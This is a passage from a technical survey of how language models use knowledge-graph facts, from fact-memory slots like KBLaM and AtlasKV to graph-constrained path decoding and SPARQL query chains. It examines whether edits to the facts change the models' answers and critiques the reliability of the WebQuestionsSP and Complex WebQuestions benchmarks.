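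A 2021 version by Verga, Sun and colleagues, *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge*, renamed the model FILM and compared it with systems that retrieve passages from Wikipedia. FILM scored 72.2% on the WebQuestionsSP questions that the graph can answer and whose answers do not appear in the training questions. RAG, one of the retrieval systems, scored 45.1% and stored about twenty times as many numbers. On TriviaQA, RAG scored 56.8% and FILM 29.1%. A fact memory helps only with questions that its triples cover, and Wikipedia's text covers far more questions.

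### Adding facts and overwriting them

Verga and colleagues tested whether the model can use new facts. For each question, they removed every training passage that mentioned both the entity in the question and the answer, along with any triple linking the two. They also dropped training questions that shared an answer with a test question. At test time, they added the removed triples to the memory without further training.

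| Facts as Experts | FreebaseQA | WebQuestionsSP |
|---|---|---|
| Facts available throughout | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| Facts hidden | 38.7 | 32.3 |
| Facts hidden in training, added at test time | 48.0 | 39.2 |

Adding the triples recovered about half of the loss on FreebaseQA and about four-fifths on WebQuestionsSP. This is good evidence that new slots work, because the two entities in each triple had never appeared together in the model's training data.

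When the facts that directly answer the questions were hidden, Facts as Experts still scored 38.7% on FreebaseQA, against 28.6% for Entities as Experts. Verga and colleagues call the two models' results close, but that is true only on WebQuestionsSP. The ten-point gap on FreebaseQA came from something other than the hidden facts. Other triples may have given useful hints, or training with a fact memory may have improved the rest of the network, much as MHGRN kept most of its gain on OpenBookQA when its graph vector was set to zeros.

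Overwriting facts is harder. Verga and colleagues replaced the answer to every FreebaseQA test question with a plausible alternative. Each replacement had to be an object of at least one of the same relations as the original answer and share at least three Wikipedia categories with it. With the altered facts in memory, the model gave the new answer to 30% of the questions. Verga and colleagues concluded that it was "still largely able to answer these questions correctly", but 30% seems too low to support that conclusion.

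The 30% may understate how well the slots work, because only 2,440 of the 3,996 test questions have a triple in the Wikidata memory that links the question to its answer. If the 30% covers all 3,996 questions, and the researchers changed only existing triples, then about 49% of the questions that an edit could affect got the new answer. About half of the edits would still have failed. Verga and colleagues attribute the failures to conflict with parametric memory, since the facts they had added earlier contradicted nothing in the training text. They left deletion to future work.

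Because they changed every answer, the test had no unrelated questions and could not measure side effects.

### Fifteen facts out of thirty-two

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, measured both. They used T-REx, a collection of 34,039 facts with questions about them, and changed 32 of the facts by replacing each object with another that occurs with the same relation. In an example from a second collection, the location of the Della Pia Glacier is changed from Antarctica to Asia. The test questions are worded differently from the training sentences, so a model can't pass by memorising a sentence.

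Zhu and colleagues first trained Facts as Experts on the original T-REx facts, and it then answered 60.38% of the questions correctly. Next, they changed the 32 facts in several ways.

| What they changed | Accuracy on the 32 modified facts | Accuracy on the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| The slots only | 46.88 | 60.38 |
| The slots and the weights that connect the memories to the network | 75.00 | 57.38 |
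| The same, plus a middle layer of the network | 78.12 | 45.22 |
| The same, plus the last layer instead of the middle one | 81.25 | 41.06 |
| The slots and all the weights | 75.00 | 53.37 |

With the slots alone, the model got 15 of the 32 modified facts right, and accuracy on the rest did not change. The edits had few side effects because a changed value can affect an answer only if the network retrieves its slot, which it does not do for a question about another glacier.

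Separate slots have an advantage over the memory of kNN-LM, a language model that looks up similar passages from its training text and the word that followed each one. When Zhu and colleagues changed these stored words, the model tended to fail on other facts that had the same original object.

Getting more of the 32 facts right required training on the new facts, which changes the weights. Without limits, such training is destructive. In BERT-Base, retraining a single layer on the modified facts raised accuracy on them to 82.5% but left it at 1.1% on everything else. Zhu and colleagues therefore capped how far any weight could move:

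minimise the loss on the modified facts, subject to max |θ − θ_old| ≤ δ

Here θ stands for the weights and δ is the cap. Retraining only the weights that connect the memories to the network gave the best balance. This fits the worked example, where the slot already holds the new fact and the problem is how much it counts relative to c.

Zhu and colleagues judged each method by the average of the two accuracies, which rises from 53.6% with the slots alone to 66.2% with the connecting weights. This average weights the 32 modified facts as heavily as the 34,007 others. The retraining fixed 9 more facts but lowered accuracy on the rest by 3 points, or about 1,000 facts. Somebody maintaining a real system would probably prefer the method in the first row of the table.

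They also found that BERT-Large, with no fact memory, could reach 77.5% accuracy on the modified facts with a drop of less than 4 points on the others. They concluded that a model with a symbolic memory is not necessarily easier to modify. That holds when the goal is high accuracy on the modified facts, but only the memory offers edits with no measured loss of accuracy on the other facts.

The test also used only 32 edited facts. A score of 15 out of 32 has a standard error of about 9 points, so the gap between 46.88% on these facts and 60.38% on ordinary ones could be chance. The model also gets about 40% of ordinary facts wrong, so some of the 17 failures on edited facts probably have nothing to do with the old fact. The overwriting test by Verga and colleagues, which had thousands of questions, is better evidence that parametric memory resists edits.

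### KBLaM: facts inside every attention layer

Facts as Experts had to learn its memories from scratch, over 500,000 training steps. *KBLAM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) attached a memory to an already trained language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, without changing its original weights. Its triples consist of a name, a property and a value, such as (Samosa Sage, purpose, to provoke thought and discussion).

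A program turns each triple into two strings, a key such as "The purpose of Samosa Sage" and a value such as "To provoke thought and discussion". An existing sentence encoder converts each string into a list of 1,536 numbers. Learned matrices, called adapters, then convert the two lists into a key and a value for each attention layer of the language model. Each pair is the same size as the key and value that the model computes for one token (a word or part of a word).

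In an ordinary attention layer, each token draws on itself and on the tokens before it. In KBLaM, each token of the prompt also draws on every fact:

y_n = [Σ_m exp(t_nm) f_m + Σ_i exp(w_ni) v_i] / [Σ_m exp(t_nm) + Σ_i exp(w_ni)]

The first sum in each bracket runs over the M facts, and the second over the prompt tokens up to n. The score t_nm compares token n with the key of fact m, and w_ni compares token n with prompt token i. The values of fact m and token i are f_m and v_i. The facts have keys and values but no queries, so they never attend to one another. A table of all the scores would have N rows, one per prompt token, and M + N columns, which is why Wang and colleagues call the design "rectangular" attention.

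KBLaM's rectangular attention takes much less computation than putting every triple in the prompt. For M triples of K tokens each and a question of N tokens, the full prompt requires on the order of (KM + N)² comparisons per layer, while KBLaM requires (M + N) × N. With 10,000 triples of 30 tokens each and a question of 20 tokens, that is about 90 billion comparisons against 200,400.

KBLaM also stores each slot independently, so an engineer who corrects a triple has to re-encode only that triple. Wang and colleagues argue that this lets users add, update or remove facts one at a time. Ordinary language models can save their keys and values for a long prompt, but changing one sentence alters the vectors for all the text after it.

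### Does attention find the right triple?

Wang and colleagues trained the adapters on about 120,000 invented triples. They used a GPT model to write the values and instructed it to keep them unrelated to the names. In one triple, the objectives of The Mamas and the Papas, a 1960s pop group, are to provide guidance and promote positive parenting. The language model can't predict such a fact, so a correct answer has to come from the memory.

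They then averaged the attention weights at layer 15 of the model's 32 layers over that layer's 32 attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. For most questions about unseen invented triples, the triple the question was about got the highest weight. Retrieval was less accurate on triples from the emails of the energy company Enron, which look very different from the training data.

On the invented triples, BM25, a standard keyword search, was slightly better than KBLaM at ranking the right triple first, and the two were about equal at ranking it in the top five. When a question reworded the name, such as "Euler's Building" for "Euler's Edifice", KBLaM did better than BM25 at every memory size.

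These results are better evidence than any offered for the graph networks' displayed paths, because they come from hundreds of questions with a known right triple. But they measure only whether attention points at the triple a person would choose, not whether the answer came from it. The pattern is also clear only at layer 15. In the early layers, the keys and values hardly differ from one triple to the next, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they serve as a general instruction about how to use the memory. When the researchers inserted the facts only at every tenth layer, the model stopped refusing questions that the memory couldn't answer.

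The triple with the highest weight may still get little of the attention. The adapters were trained with at most 100 triples at a time, and with many more the facts would draw too much attention away from the question. At test time, Wang and colleagues therefore multiply each fact's exponential by 100/M, where M is the number of triples. As an invented example, suppose the right triple has a score of 5, all the others have 0, and the exponentials for the prompt add up to 100. With 100 triples, the right one gets about 43% of the attention. With 10,000, it still ranks first among the triples but gets less than 1%, unless its score rises by about 4.6 to offset the scaling.

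The same formula makes facts compete when the model uses them, even though they are stored independently. Adding a thousand triples doesn't change the vectors of the old ones, but it does change the share each old one gets. A test of side effects would show whether this matters in practice.

The experiments offer indirect evidence on adding and deleting facts. Each test question came with its own randomly chosen set of triples, which the model could use without retraining. When the triple it needed was missing, the model could often detect this and refuse to answer. As the memory grew, it increasingly refused questions it should have answered, though less so than the same language model with the triples in its prompt. The experiments provide little evidence on overwriting, because the language model could not answer these questions on its own and so had little in its parametric memory for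 the slots to contradict. In Facts as Experts, edits failed where they contradicted parametric memory.

### A billion slots

The memory KBLaM needs grows in proportion to the number of triples. The developers of KARLA, a later model that looks up facts while writing, also criticise this limit. In *AtlasKV*, Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) report that KBLaM needs more than 40 gigabytes of memory on the graphics processor for 100,000 triples, while their own system handles a billion triples with less than 20 gigabytes.

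It does this by searching in stages. A program groups similar keys into clusters and groups the clusters again, which gives three levels. For a billion triples, the top level has 1,000 keys, the middle level a million, and the bottom level all billion, and each key in the upper levels is an average of about 1,000 keys below it. The model scores the 1,000 top keys and keeps the best 128. It then scores the 128,000 keys below those and keeps 64, and finally scores 64,000 individual triples and keeps 16. The total is

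(1 + 128 + 64) × ∛M = 193 × 1,000 = 193,000

scores per token instead of a billion. The other keys wait in the computer's ordinary memory. Moving them back and forth takes time, and with 10,000 triples an answer took 6.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.1 seconds without the staged search.

Huang and colleagues also changed the training data. KBLaM's invented triples have only three properties: description, objectives and purpose. AtlasKV trains on 20,000 triples from a large graph that a program extracted from text. The relations are rewritten as nouns, so keys include "the cause of World records" and "the rank of Ramble On".

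They tested both systems on three collections that neither had trained on. The table gives the share of questions for which the right triple got the highest weight at layer 15. KBLaM's figures come from the better of two training runs.

| Source of the triples | Number of triples | KBLaM | AtlasKV | AtlasKV without staged search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 100 | 50.9 | 67.3 | 76.4 |
| Enron | 10,000 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 27.3 |
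| ATLAS-Pes2o | 100 | 25.5 | 87.3 | 92.7 |
| ATLAS-Pes2o | 10,000 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 47.3 |
| ATLAS-CC | 100 | 23.6 | 89.1 | 96.4 |
| ATLAS-CC | 10,000 | 3.6 | 40.0 | 61.8 |

AtlasKV is clearly a better retriever than KBLaM, and most of its advantage comes from the training data, since the version without staged search leads by even more. The percentages are all multiples of 1/55, which suggests about 55 questions per score and a standard error of up to 7 points, so the margins are rough. With a larger sentence encoder, AtlasKV's lead disappeared on 10,000 Enron triples (19.0% against 20.7%) but stayed large on the other two collections.

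The billion triples in the paper's title refer to a result about computer memory, not accuracy. The accuracy tables go up to only 10,000 triples, where the full system ranks the correct triple first in 16% to 53% of cases, depending on the collection and the sentence encoder. Another experiment, on search settings, used 100,000 triples. These results do not suggest that the system could reliably find one fact among a billion.

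Huang and colleagues asked the model questions whose answers were missing from a memory of 100 triples but present in one of 10,000. GPT-4o graded the answers on a 100-point scale. With the larger memory, the average score rose from 10.8 to 46.4 on ATLAS-CC and from 13.6 to 50.7 on ATLAS-Pes2o. The model evidently uses added facts, even when thousands of irrelevant ones are added with them.

They also trained a version with keys and values paired at random. At first, its training loss, a measure of error, fell as fast as the correct version's. Then the correct version's loss dropped sharply, while the random version's kept falling slowly. This resembles the control with shuffled facts that earlier studies lacked, although it compares training errors rather than answers to new questions. Huang and colleagues reported no test in which they overwrote or deleted a fact.

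They acknowledge that treating each triple as an independent item with its own slot loses the graph's structure and makes it harder to answer questions that require several linked facts. Chao Wang had made the same complaint about single triples in 2019.

### Graph embeddings without slots

Nishat, Coletta and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy*, kept more of the graph's structure and gave up the slots. Their system, ALIGNed-LLM, uses TransE, a method that gives each entity and relation an embedding such that, for every triple,

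subject + relation ≈ object.

Each question comes with the name of one entity. The system looks up that entity's TransE embedding, uses a learned layer to map it into the language model's embedding space, and adds it to the question as if it were another word. This is meant to help the model tell similar entities apart. In an example from a central bank, a language model trained on the ownership graph confuses BetaCorp with Beta Corp Spa and so names the wrong company as the controller of a bank.

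Nishat and colleagues compared each model with a version trained on the same questions and answers but without the embeddings. On the central bank's data, exact match rose from 76.6% to 90.1% for TinyLlama and from 64.8% to 71.3% for the much larger Vicuna. On questions from Wikidata, Vicuna gained only 0.7 points, or about 4 of 633 questions. Mistral gained 38 points on the same questions, but without embeddings it scored just 22.1%, far below the smaller TinyLlama's 53.9%. Much of Mistral's gain may therefore reflect a poor starting point.

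They describe updates as easy because only the embeddings need to change. But an entity's embedding summarises all its facts at once, so there is no separate place to correct one of them. Suppose BetaCorp is at (1, 1) and "controls" is (2, 0), which leads from BetaCorp to AlphaCorp at (3, 1). "Based in" is (0, 3), which leads from BetaCorp to Italy at (1, 4). If BetaCorp sells AlphaCorp and buys GammaCorp, which is at (5, 2), we could move BetaCorp to (3, 2), but "based in" would then no longer lead from it to Italy. Changing "controls" to (4, 1) instead would fix BetaCorp but disturb the facts about every other company that controls something.

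Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and retraining TransE could find a better compromise, but changing one fact would still move many vectors. The language model was also trained on answers from the old graph, so its weights may still encode the old owner. Nishat and colleagues did not test whether an update changes the answers.

### A slot with an address

The four tests separate two properties that are easy to confuse in these systems: whether people can address a slot and whether they can read its contents. People can address a slot if they know which triple it stands for and can change it without changing the others. They can read its contents only if they can tell what the network will take from it. Facts as Experts, KBLaM and AtlasKV all have slots that people can address but not read. People can read the triple from which a program made the slot's vectors, but it serves only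 as a label.

A slot's label can be accurate even when its vector has lost part of the fact. Wang and colleagues warn that KBLaM may fail to reproduce exact names and numbers because each value must fit into a fixed-length vector. One of AtlasKV's sample answers shows a mild case. The stored fact is that Morocco considers synthetic biology "a new and emerging issue", but the model writes that it should be "considered as a new frontier". The model evidently used the right slot but changed the wording and some of the meaning. If someone corrected a company's revenue from 412 to 421 million, the label would be right immediately, but the old and new vectors might be too similar for the answer to change. ALIGNed-LLM does not even give each fact its own address, since its smallest unit is an entity with all its facts.

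A successful overwrite is stronger evidence for the cause test than an attention weight. When Facts as Experts switched to the new object for 15 of the 32 facts, the edited slots were almost certainly the reason, since Zhu and colleagues had changed nothing else. For the other 17, the model may have retrieved the right slot but still answered from its parametric memory, which would make the displayed fact a misleading explanation. The weight λ can help identify such cases because it measures how much the fact memory contributes to the final blend. KBLaM has no single equivalent weight, since its facts enter at many layers and attention is recomputed for every token.

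Deleting a fact would be the hardest edit. Removing the birthplace slot from Facts as Experts would leave Darwin's embedding in the entity memory. That embedding and the network's other weights were trained on sentences that mention where he was born, so the model might well still answer "United Kingdom".

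## Facts in the prompt, constrained paths and executed queries, 2023–2026

Large language models such as ChatGPT accept facts as ordinary text, so a program no longer has to turn each triple into a vector first. From 2023, many researchers put the triples directly in the prompt. This method passes the reading test, because a person can read the exact text the model receives. It may still fail the cause test and the edit test, because the model can answer from parametric memory.

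Other designs leave the model less freedom. They range from giving the model some triples to read without constraining its output, to having it choose the relations for a query and taking the answer from the graph.

### Two benchmarks without passages

Researchers mostly compare these systems on WebQuestionsSP, one of the test sets for Facts as Experts, and on Complex WebQuestions. The answers to both come from Freebase. WebQuestionsSP has 1,639 test questions, most of which need only one link in the graph. Complex WebQuestions builds on it with harder questions, such as which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. The Complex WebQuestions test set has 3,520 questions. Liu, Zhou and Wang count 2,266 with a constraint like the fight song and 560 that need a chain of three or more links (*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question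 Answering with Large Language Models*, 2026).

The usual score is the hit rate, the share of questions a system answers correctly. Many questions have several answers, so researchers also report F1 over the full set of answers. Some papers count a hit if a right answer appears anywhere in the output, while others count only the first answer, so small differences in hit rate between papers mean little.

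### Triples in the prompt

In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a list of Freebase paths chosen for each question. Its hit rate rose from 66.8% to 81.5% on WebQuestionsSP and from 39.9% to 52.7% on Complex WebQuestions.

They also ran a control that most earlier studies lacked, by giving their own fine-tuned model paths chosen at random.

| Paths in the prompt | F1, WebQuestionsSP | F1, Complex WebQuestions |
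|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the question | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| None | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Random | 35.2 | 37.6 |

The large gap between chosen and random paths is good evidence that the gain comes from the content of the facts, not just from the extra text in the prompt. Random paths are worse than none only on WebQuestionsSP, although Luo and colleagues state this conclusion without that limit. The 14-point loss on that dataset also shows that the model doesn't reliably ignore irrelevant facts.

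Accuracy depends heavily on which facts go into the prompt. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a simple method that turns every path near the question's entities into a sentence and puts the ten sentences with embeddings closest to the question's into the prompt. The hit rate on WebQuestionsSP ranged from 66.9% to 79.0%, depending on the embedding model. When they gave ChatGPT all the paths within two links of the question's entities, F1 was 52.9, compared with 73.2 for their full system.

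Putting knowledge-graph facts in the prompt guarantees only that the model receives them. The model can ignore them, misread them or combine them with what it learned in training, and its output doesn't show which of these happened.

### Letting the model explore the graph

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has the language model select which facts to fetch. The model first picks out the entities in the question. A program then lists the relations attached to them in the graph, and the model keeps the three most promising. The program looks up the entities at the other end of those relations, and the model again keeps three.

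The model next judges whether the paths found so far are enough to answer the question. If they are, it writes an answer. Otherwise the search goes one link further, up to three links. This method is called beam search, and its width N is the number of paths kept at each step. With a maximum depth of D, one question takes up to

2ND + D + 1 calls to the model,

or 22 calls when N and D are both 3.

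With GPT-4, Think-on-Graph reached a hit rate of 82.6% on WebQuestionsSP, compared with 67.3% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step without a graph. On Complex WebQuestions, the paper gives 67.6% in one table and 69.5% in another, apparently because the results of two versions of the system were swapped. GPT-4 alone scored 46.0%.

Every triple the program fetches exists in the graph, but the answer may not come from those triples. If three rounds of search find too little, the model answers entirely from memory. Sun and colleagues found that about 20% of the system's correct answers relied only on the model's own knowledge, and another 7% combined it with the graph. In one example, the graph has no relation for Australia's majority party. The search finds that Anthony Albanese is prime minister, and the model supplies his party from memory. Using the model's memory makes the system more useful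 when the graph is incomplete, but it means correcting the graph won't correct every answer.

Sun and colleagues also compared the explored paths with the relations in the benchmarks' reference queries. About 30% of correct answers came with paths that matched the reference exactly, and about 21% with paths that shared no relations with it. They take the second group as a sign that the system finds new routes to the answer, but the model may have produced some of these answers from memory, without using the paths.

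The paper includes one example of a successful edit. Asked for the spring training stadium of the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic, the system answered "Bright House Field", an outdated name. The displayed path led to the triple with the old name, which a user could have corrected before asking again. This is the kind of control Wang called for in the survey, but the researchers chose the example themselves and did not report a success rate over many edits or any side effects.

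### Planning the relations first

Reasoning on Graphs separates planning from lookup. Its model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, first writes a plan that consists only of relations. For "Who is the child of Alice?", the plan might be "married to" followed by "father of". A program then follows these relations from Alice and finds

Alice → married to → Bob → father of → Charlie.

The same model reads all the paths the program found and writes the answer. The only name in the plan is the starting point, so the plan still works if the graph changes. If someone corrects Bob's child from Charlie to Dana, the same plan retrieves Dana.

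To train the model to plan, Luo and colleagues took the shortest paths in Freebase from the entities in each training question to its answer. The system generates three plans per question. Its hit rate was 85.7% on WebQuestionsSP and 62.6% on Complex WebQuestions.

The model still has to filter out many wrong answers in the final reading step. Returning every entity at the end of a retrieved path gives a precision of only 46.9% on WebQuestionsSP and 18.9% on Complex WebQuestions. When the model chooses among these entities, precision rises to 74.8% and 57.7%.

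One of the paper's examples shows why the path can't fully explain that choice. The question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The program finds two paths that go from the World Series to the St. Louis Cardinals and then through the same stadium relation, one to Busch Stadium and the other to Roger Dean Stadium. The model correctly answers "Busch Stadium" and gives the first path as its reason, but the second path would justify "Roger Dean Stadium" equally well. Something other than the relations in the path must have decided between them, and parametric memory is an obvious candidate.

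A plan may also match no path in the graph, because the model can write a sequence of relations that doesn't exist there. In their later paper, Luo and colleagues cite another team's finding of 33% hallucination errors in the system's reasoning.

### Allowing only paths that exist

Graph-constrained Reasoning prevents this kind of error while the model is generating text. A program collects all paths of up to two links from the question's entities, converts them to text, and stores them in a prefix tree, where paths with the same beginning share a branch until they diverge.

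A language model writes one token at a time by giving each possible next token a probability. While it writes a path, the system multiplies each probability by C, which checks the token against the tree:

P(path) = Π_i P(token i | question, earlier tokens) × C(token i | earlier tokens)

C is 1 if the text so far, including the new token, is the beginning of some path in the tree, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore can't finish a path that isn't in the graph. After the path ends, C no longer applies, and the model writes a proposed answer.

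The system keeps ten paths with their proposed answers and passes them to a second, general model, such as ChatGPT, which writes the final answer without constraints.

### A small tree by hand

One question in the paper asks where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. A simplified tree could contain three paths:

- JaMarcus Russell → place of birth → Mobile
- JaMarcus Russell → place of birth → Mobile → contained by → Alabama
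- JaMarcus Russell → team → Oakland Raiders

For simplicity, suppose each name or relation is a single token, and that after "JaMarcus Russell" the model gives "place of birth" a probability of 0.6, "hometown" 0.3 and "team" 0.1. The tree has no branch for "hometown", so C removes it.

Suppose that after "place of birth" the model wrongly assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Tampa" and only 0.2 to "Mobile". After either city, it assigns 0.9 to ending the path and 0.1 to continuing with "contained by". After "team", it assigns 0.8 to "Oakland Raiders". All other steps have a probability of 1.

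| Path from JaMarcus Russell | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| place of birth → Tampa | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 | 0 |
| place of birth → Mobile | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.108 | 0.108 |
| place of birth → Mobile → contained by → Alabama | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012 | 0.012 |
| team → Oakland Raiders | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.080 | 0.080 |

The tree removes the false path to Tampa, and the path to Mobile ranks first. But it scores only slightly higher than the path to the Raiders, which is also in the graph but doesn't answer the question. If the model had given "Mobile" a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the score of its path would have fallen to 0.054 and the path to the Raiders would have ranked first. The tree guarantees that a path exists in the graph, but the path's relevance still depends on the model's probabilities.

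If someone edits the graph to make Tampa the birthplace, the model can no longer write the path to Mobile once the program rebuilds the tree. The edit therefore controls the path, but not necessarily the answer. In the real experiment, the model without a tree wrote a path from Russell's place of birth to Tampa and then answered "Mobile, Alabama". With the tree, it could do the same after the edit, because the tree doesn't constrain the answer. The program can also build trees in advance to save time, but then an edit has no effect until someone updates the stored tree.

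### What the constraint achieved

Graph-constrained Reasoning with ChatGPT as the second model reached a hit rate of 92.6% on WebQuestionsSP and 72.7% on Complex WebQuestions. With GPT-4o-mini, the hit rates were 92.2% and 75.8%.

Luo and colleagues then removed the constraint. Accuracy fell on WebQuestionsSP but hardly changed on Complex WebQuestions, even though the share of right answers there that came with a path in the graph dropped from 100% to 48.1%. The model evidently didn't need a real path to reach the rest. With the constraint on, the same kind of answer would come with a real path, and a person looking at it couldn't tell that the path was unnecessary.

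The paper defines the "faithful reasoning ratio" as the share of correct answers whose paths exist in the graph. It does not measure whether the path caused the answer, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by "faithful".

The constraint also requires a model that can choose well among real paths. Luo and colleagues trained theirs on about 210,000 examples of questions with paths and answers. Without this training, Llama 3.1 8B chose paths that gave ChatGPT a final hit rate of only 28.3% on WebQuestionsSP, compared with 59.3% without any graph. Every path ChatGPT received was real, so true but irrelevant facts can greatly reduce accuracy. After training, even a model with half a billion parameters raised the hit rate to 87.5%.

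The method needed two model calls and 3.6 seconds per question on WebQuestionsSP, compared with 11.6 calls and 16.1 seconds for Think-on-Graph. However, the tree grows quickly as paths get longer, and accuracy fell when it included paths of three or four links. The main experiments therefore stop at two links, so the model cannot write the full path for some of the longer questions.

### Running a query

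The Compositional Chain-of-Relations, from August 2026, relies most on the graph to produce the answer. The language model chooses relations, and a program turns them into a query in SPARQL, a standard language for searching graphs. The query then returns the entities.

Liu and colleagues developed it partly in response to a weakness in Think-on-Graph. One of their examples asks which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. The graph lists 97 winners. A search that keeps three entities at each step drops 94 of them, so it misses every director who worked only with those 94. Some Freebase entities also appear only as codes, such as "m.0f4vbz" for Adrien Brody, so the language model can't judge whether to keep them.

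The newer system builds a main chain of relations without choosing among the entities along the way. In this example, the chain runs from the award to its winners and then to the directors they worked with. At each step, a program lists the relations that could come next, and the language model keeps the best three. The program saves the alternatives so it can return to them later.

The model then judges whether the chain is correct and complete so far, and whether it has reached the kind of thing the question asks for. Depending on these judgments, the system extends the chain, goes back to a saved alternative, stops, or starts a second chain for a remaining constraint. In this example, the second chain goes from the directors to their nationalities and keeps only the American directors.

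If E_cand is the set of entities that the main chain reaches and E_con is the set that also meets the constraint, the answer is

E_final = E_cand ∩ E_con.

Suppose the main chain returns only Steven Spielberg and Tom Hooper. Hooper is British, so E_con contains only Spielberg, who is the answer. If someone changed Hooper's nationality in the graph to American, the same query would return both directors. A person can predict the effect of this edit without knowing the language model's weights.

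This gives much stronger control than putting a triple in a prompt. As long as the system completes both chains, the answer is whatever the query returns, so the facts that match the query directly determine it. Editing an unrelated fact can't change what a given query returns, but it could affect the answer indirectly by changing the list of relations from which the model builds the chains. Liu and colleagues reported no edit test that would show how often this happens.

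The guarantee also has two gaps. If the system can't build the second chain, the language model uses its own memory to filter the candidates. If it can't build the main chain, the model answers without the graph. Liu and colleagues measure how often answers depend on these fallbacks. The fallbacks improve accuracy, but they could undermine deletions, because removing a fact may make the chain fail, and the model may then give the old answer from memory.

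In the question about Nate Robinson, the main chain finds eight teams, and the fight song narrows them to the Washington Huskies football team. The system used six model calls. Think-on-Graph used 32 and gave the university instead of the team.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, the system reached a hit rate of 85.1% on WebQuestionsSP and 66.0% on Complex WebQuestions. The researchers then tested GPT-4.1-mini on Complex WebQuestions with and without the second chain. Removing the chain left constraints to the model's memory and lowered the hit rate from 67.0% to 60.3%, so checking constraints against the graph helps.

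### Tighter control and accuracy

The hit rates don't simply rise as the graph gets more control over the answer.

| System | Model that writes the answer or builds the query | WebQuestionsSP | Complex WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected paths in the prompt | ChatGPT | 81.5 | 52.7 |
| Think-on-Graph | ChatGPT | 76.2 | 57.1 or 58.9 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | Llama 2, fine-tuned | 85.7 | 62.6 |
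| Graph-constrained Reasoning | ChatGPT, after a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 92.6 | 72.7 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | GPT-3.5-turbo | 85.1 | 66.0 |

Training is probably part of the reason. Graph-constrained Reasoning uses a model trained on questions from these two benchmarks, while the Compositional Chain-of-Relations needs at most five examples in its prompts. Liu and colleagues describe their system as the most accurate on Complex WebQuestions, but their comparison leaves out Graph-constrained Reasoning, which had scored higher two years earlier. Another trained system in their table also has a higher F1 on that benchmark, 60.6 against 57.5. On WebQuestionsSP, their system has a higher F1 than Graph-constrained Reasoning, 77.9 against 73.2.

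Users who need to correct facts may reasonably accept a lower hit rate in return for a query whose result they can predict, but there is less reason for this trade-off when users only want as many correct answers as possible.

### Missing facts, wrong entities and misread questions

Gaps in the graph cause more errors when a system depends more on it for answers. Asked who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*, Graph-constrained Reasoning answered "Ken Barlow", because the graph had no fact about the actor. A language model might well have given the correct answer, William Roache, without the graph.

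A system can also follow true facts that answer a different question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the same system produced a real path from Bligh through a government position to Queensland, but the right answer is South Brisbane. The path is easy to read and might convince someone who doesn't notice that it answers a question about her job.

Errors can arise even earlier, when a program matches names in the question to entities in the graph. One question in WebQuestionsSP is what George Wilson does for a living, but the name belongs to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a character in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace*, and several athletes. If the program picks the wrong Wilson, every path in a prefix tree will be true but about the wrong person. The Reasoning on Graphs experiments assume that this matching is correct, so their scores don't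 include such errors.

These problems persist in *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require finding an entity, looking up its properties and doing a calculation. Of the errors people found when checking its questions, 35% came from outdated or wrong graph data and 28% from descriptions that fitted more than one entity. Much of the outdated data came from financial filings, whose figures change every quarter.

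### An audit of the reference answers

The benchmark scores are less reliable than they look. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, manually checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets. They judged only 52% of 100 sampled WebQuestionsSP items and 49.3% of 300 sampled Complex WebQuestions items to be correct. The samples are small, but even allowing for sampling error, a large share of both benchmarks is faulty.

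Some reference answers are wrong. For example, the reference answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". Others are incomplete or out of date, and some questions have no definite answer, such as what to do with children in Atlanta today. Exact matching adds errors, such as rejecting "Australian dollar" when the reference answer is "AUD".

A system can still score above 90% on such a benchmark. A hit requires only one match, so an incomplete list of answers has little effect on the score. Systems trained on the benchmark can also learn its patterns, and systems that use Freebase will repeat its outdated facts. For example, WebQuestionsSP includes a question about who is president of Peru now, and the expected answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. On this question, a system that reads the old graph scores higher than a language model that names the current president.

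This makes the benefit of a graph look larger than it is. Results from Think-on-Graph offer some support for this. With ChatGPT, its hit rate on a sample of WebQuestionsSP fell from 76.2% with Freebase to 68.6% with Wikidata. Sun and colleagues note that the benchmark was built on Freebase, but also that Wikidata's size makes it harder to search.

### What a graph still adds

Zhang and colleagues built a new benchmark to address these faults. GPT-4.1 wrote questions from small parts of Wikidata, and a program ran a query to check each answer. People audited 300 of the questions and found 289 correct. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) also introduces a benchmark with a human audit, in which two people rated each audited question.

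The new benchmark by Zhang and colleagues suggests that knowledge graphs help less than earlier results indicated. The figures below are accuracy on its 1,079 test questions, where a language model marked an answer correct if it meant the same as the reference.

| Model | No graph | With a graph system | With the exact supporting triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 12.3 | 27.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 59.0 to 60.2 | 84.9 |

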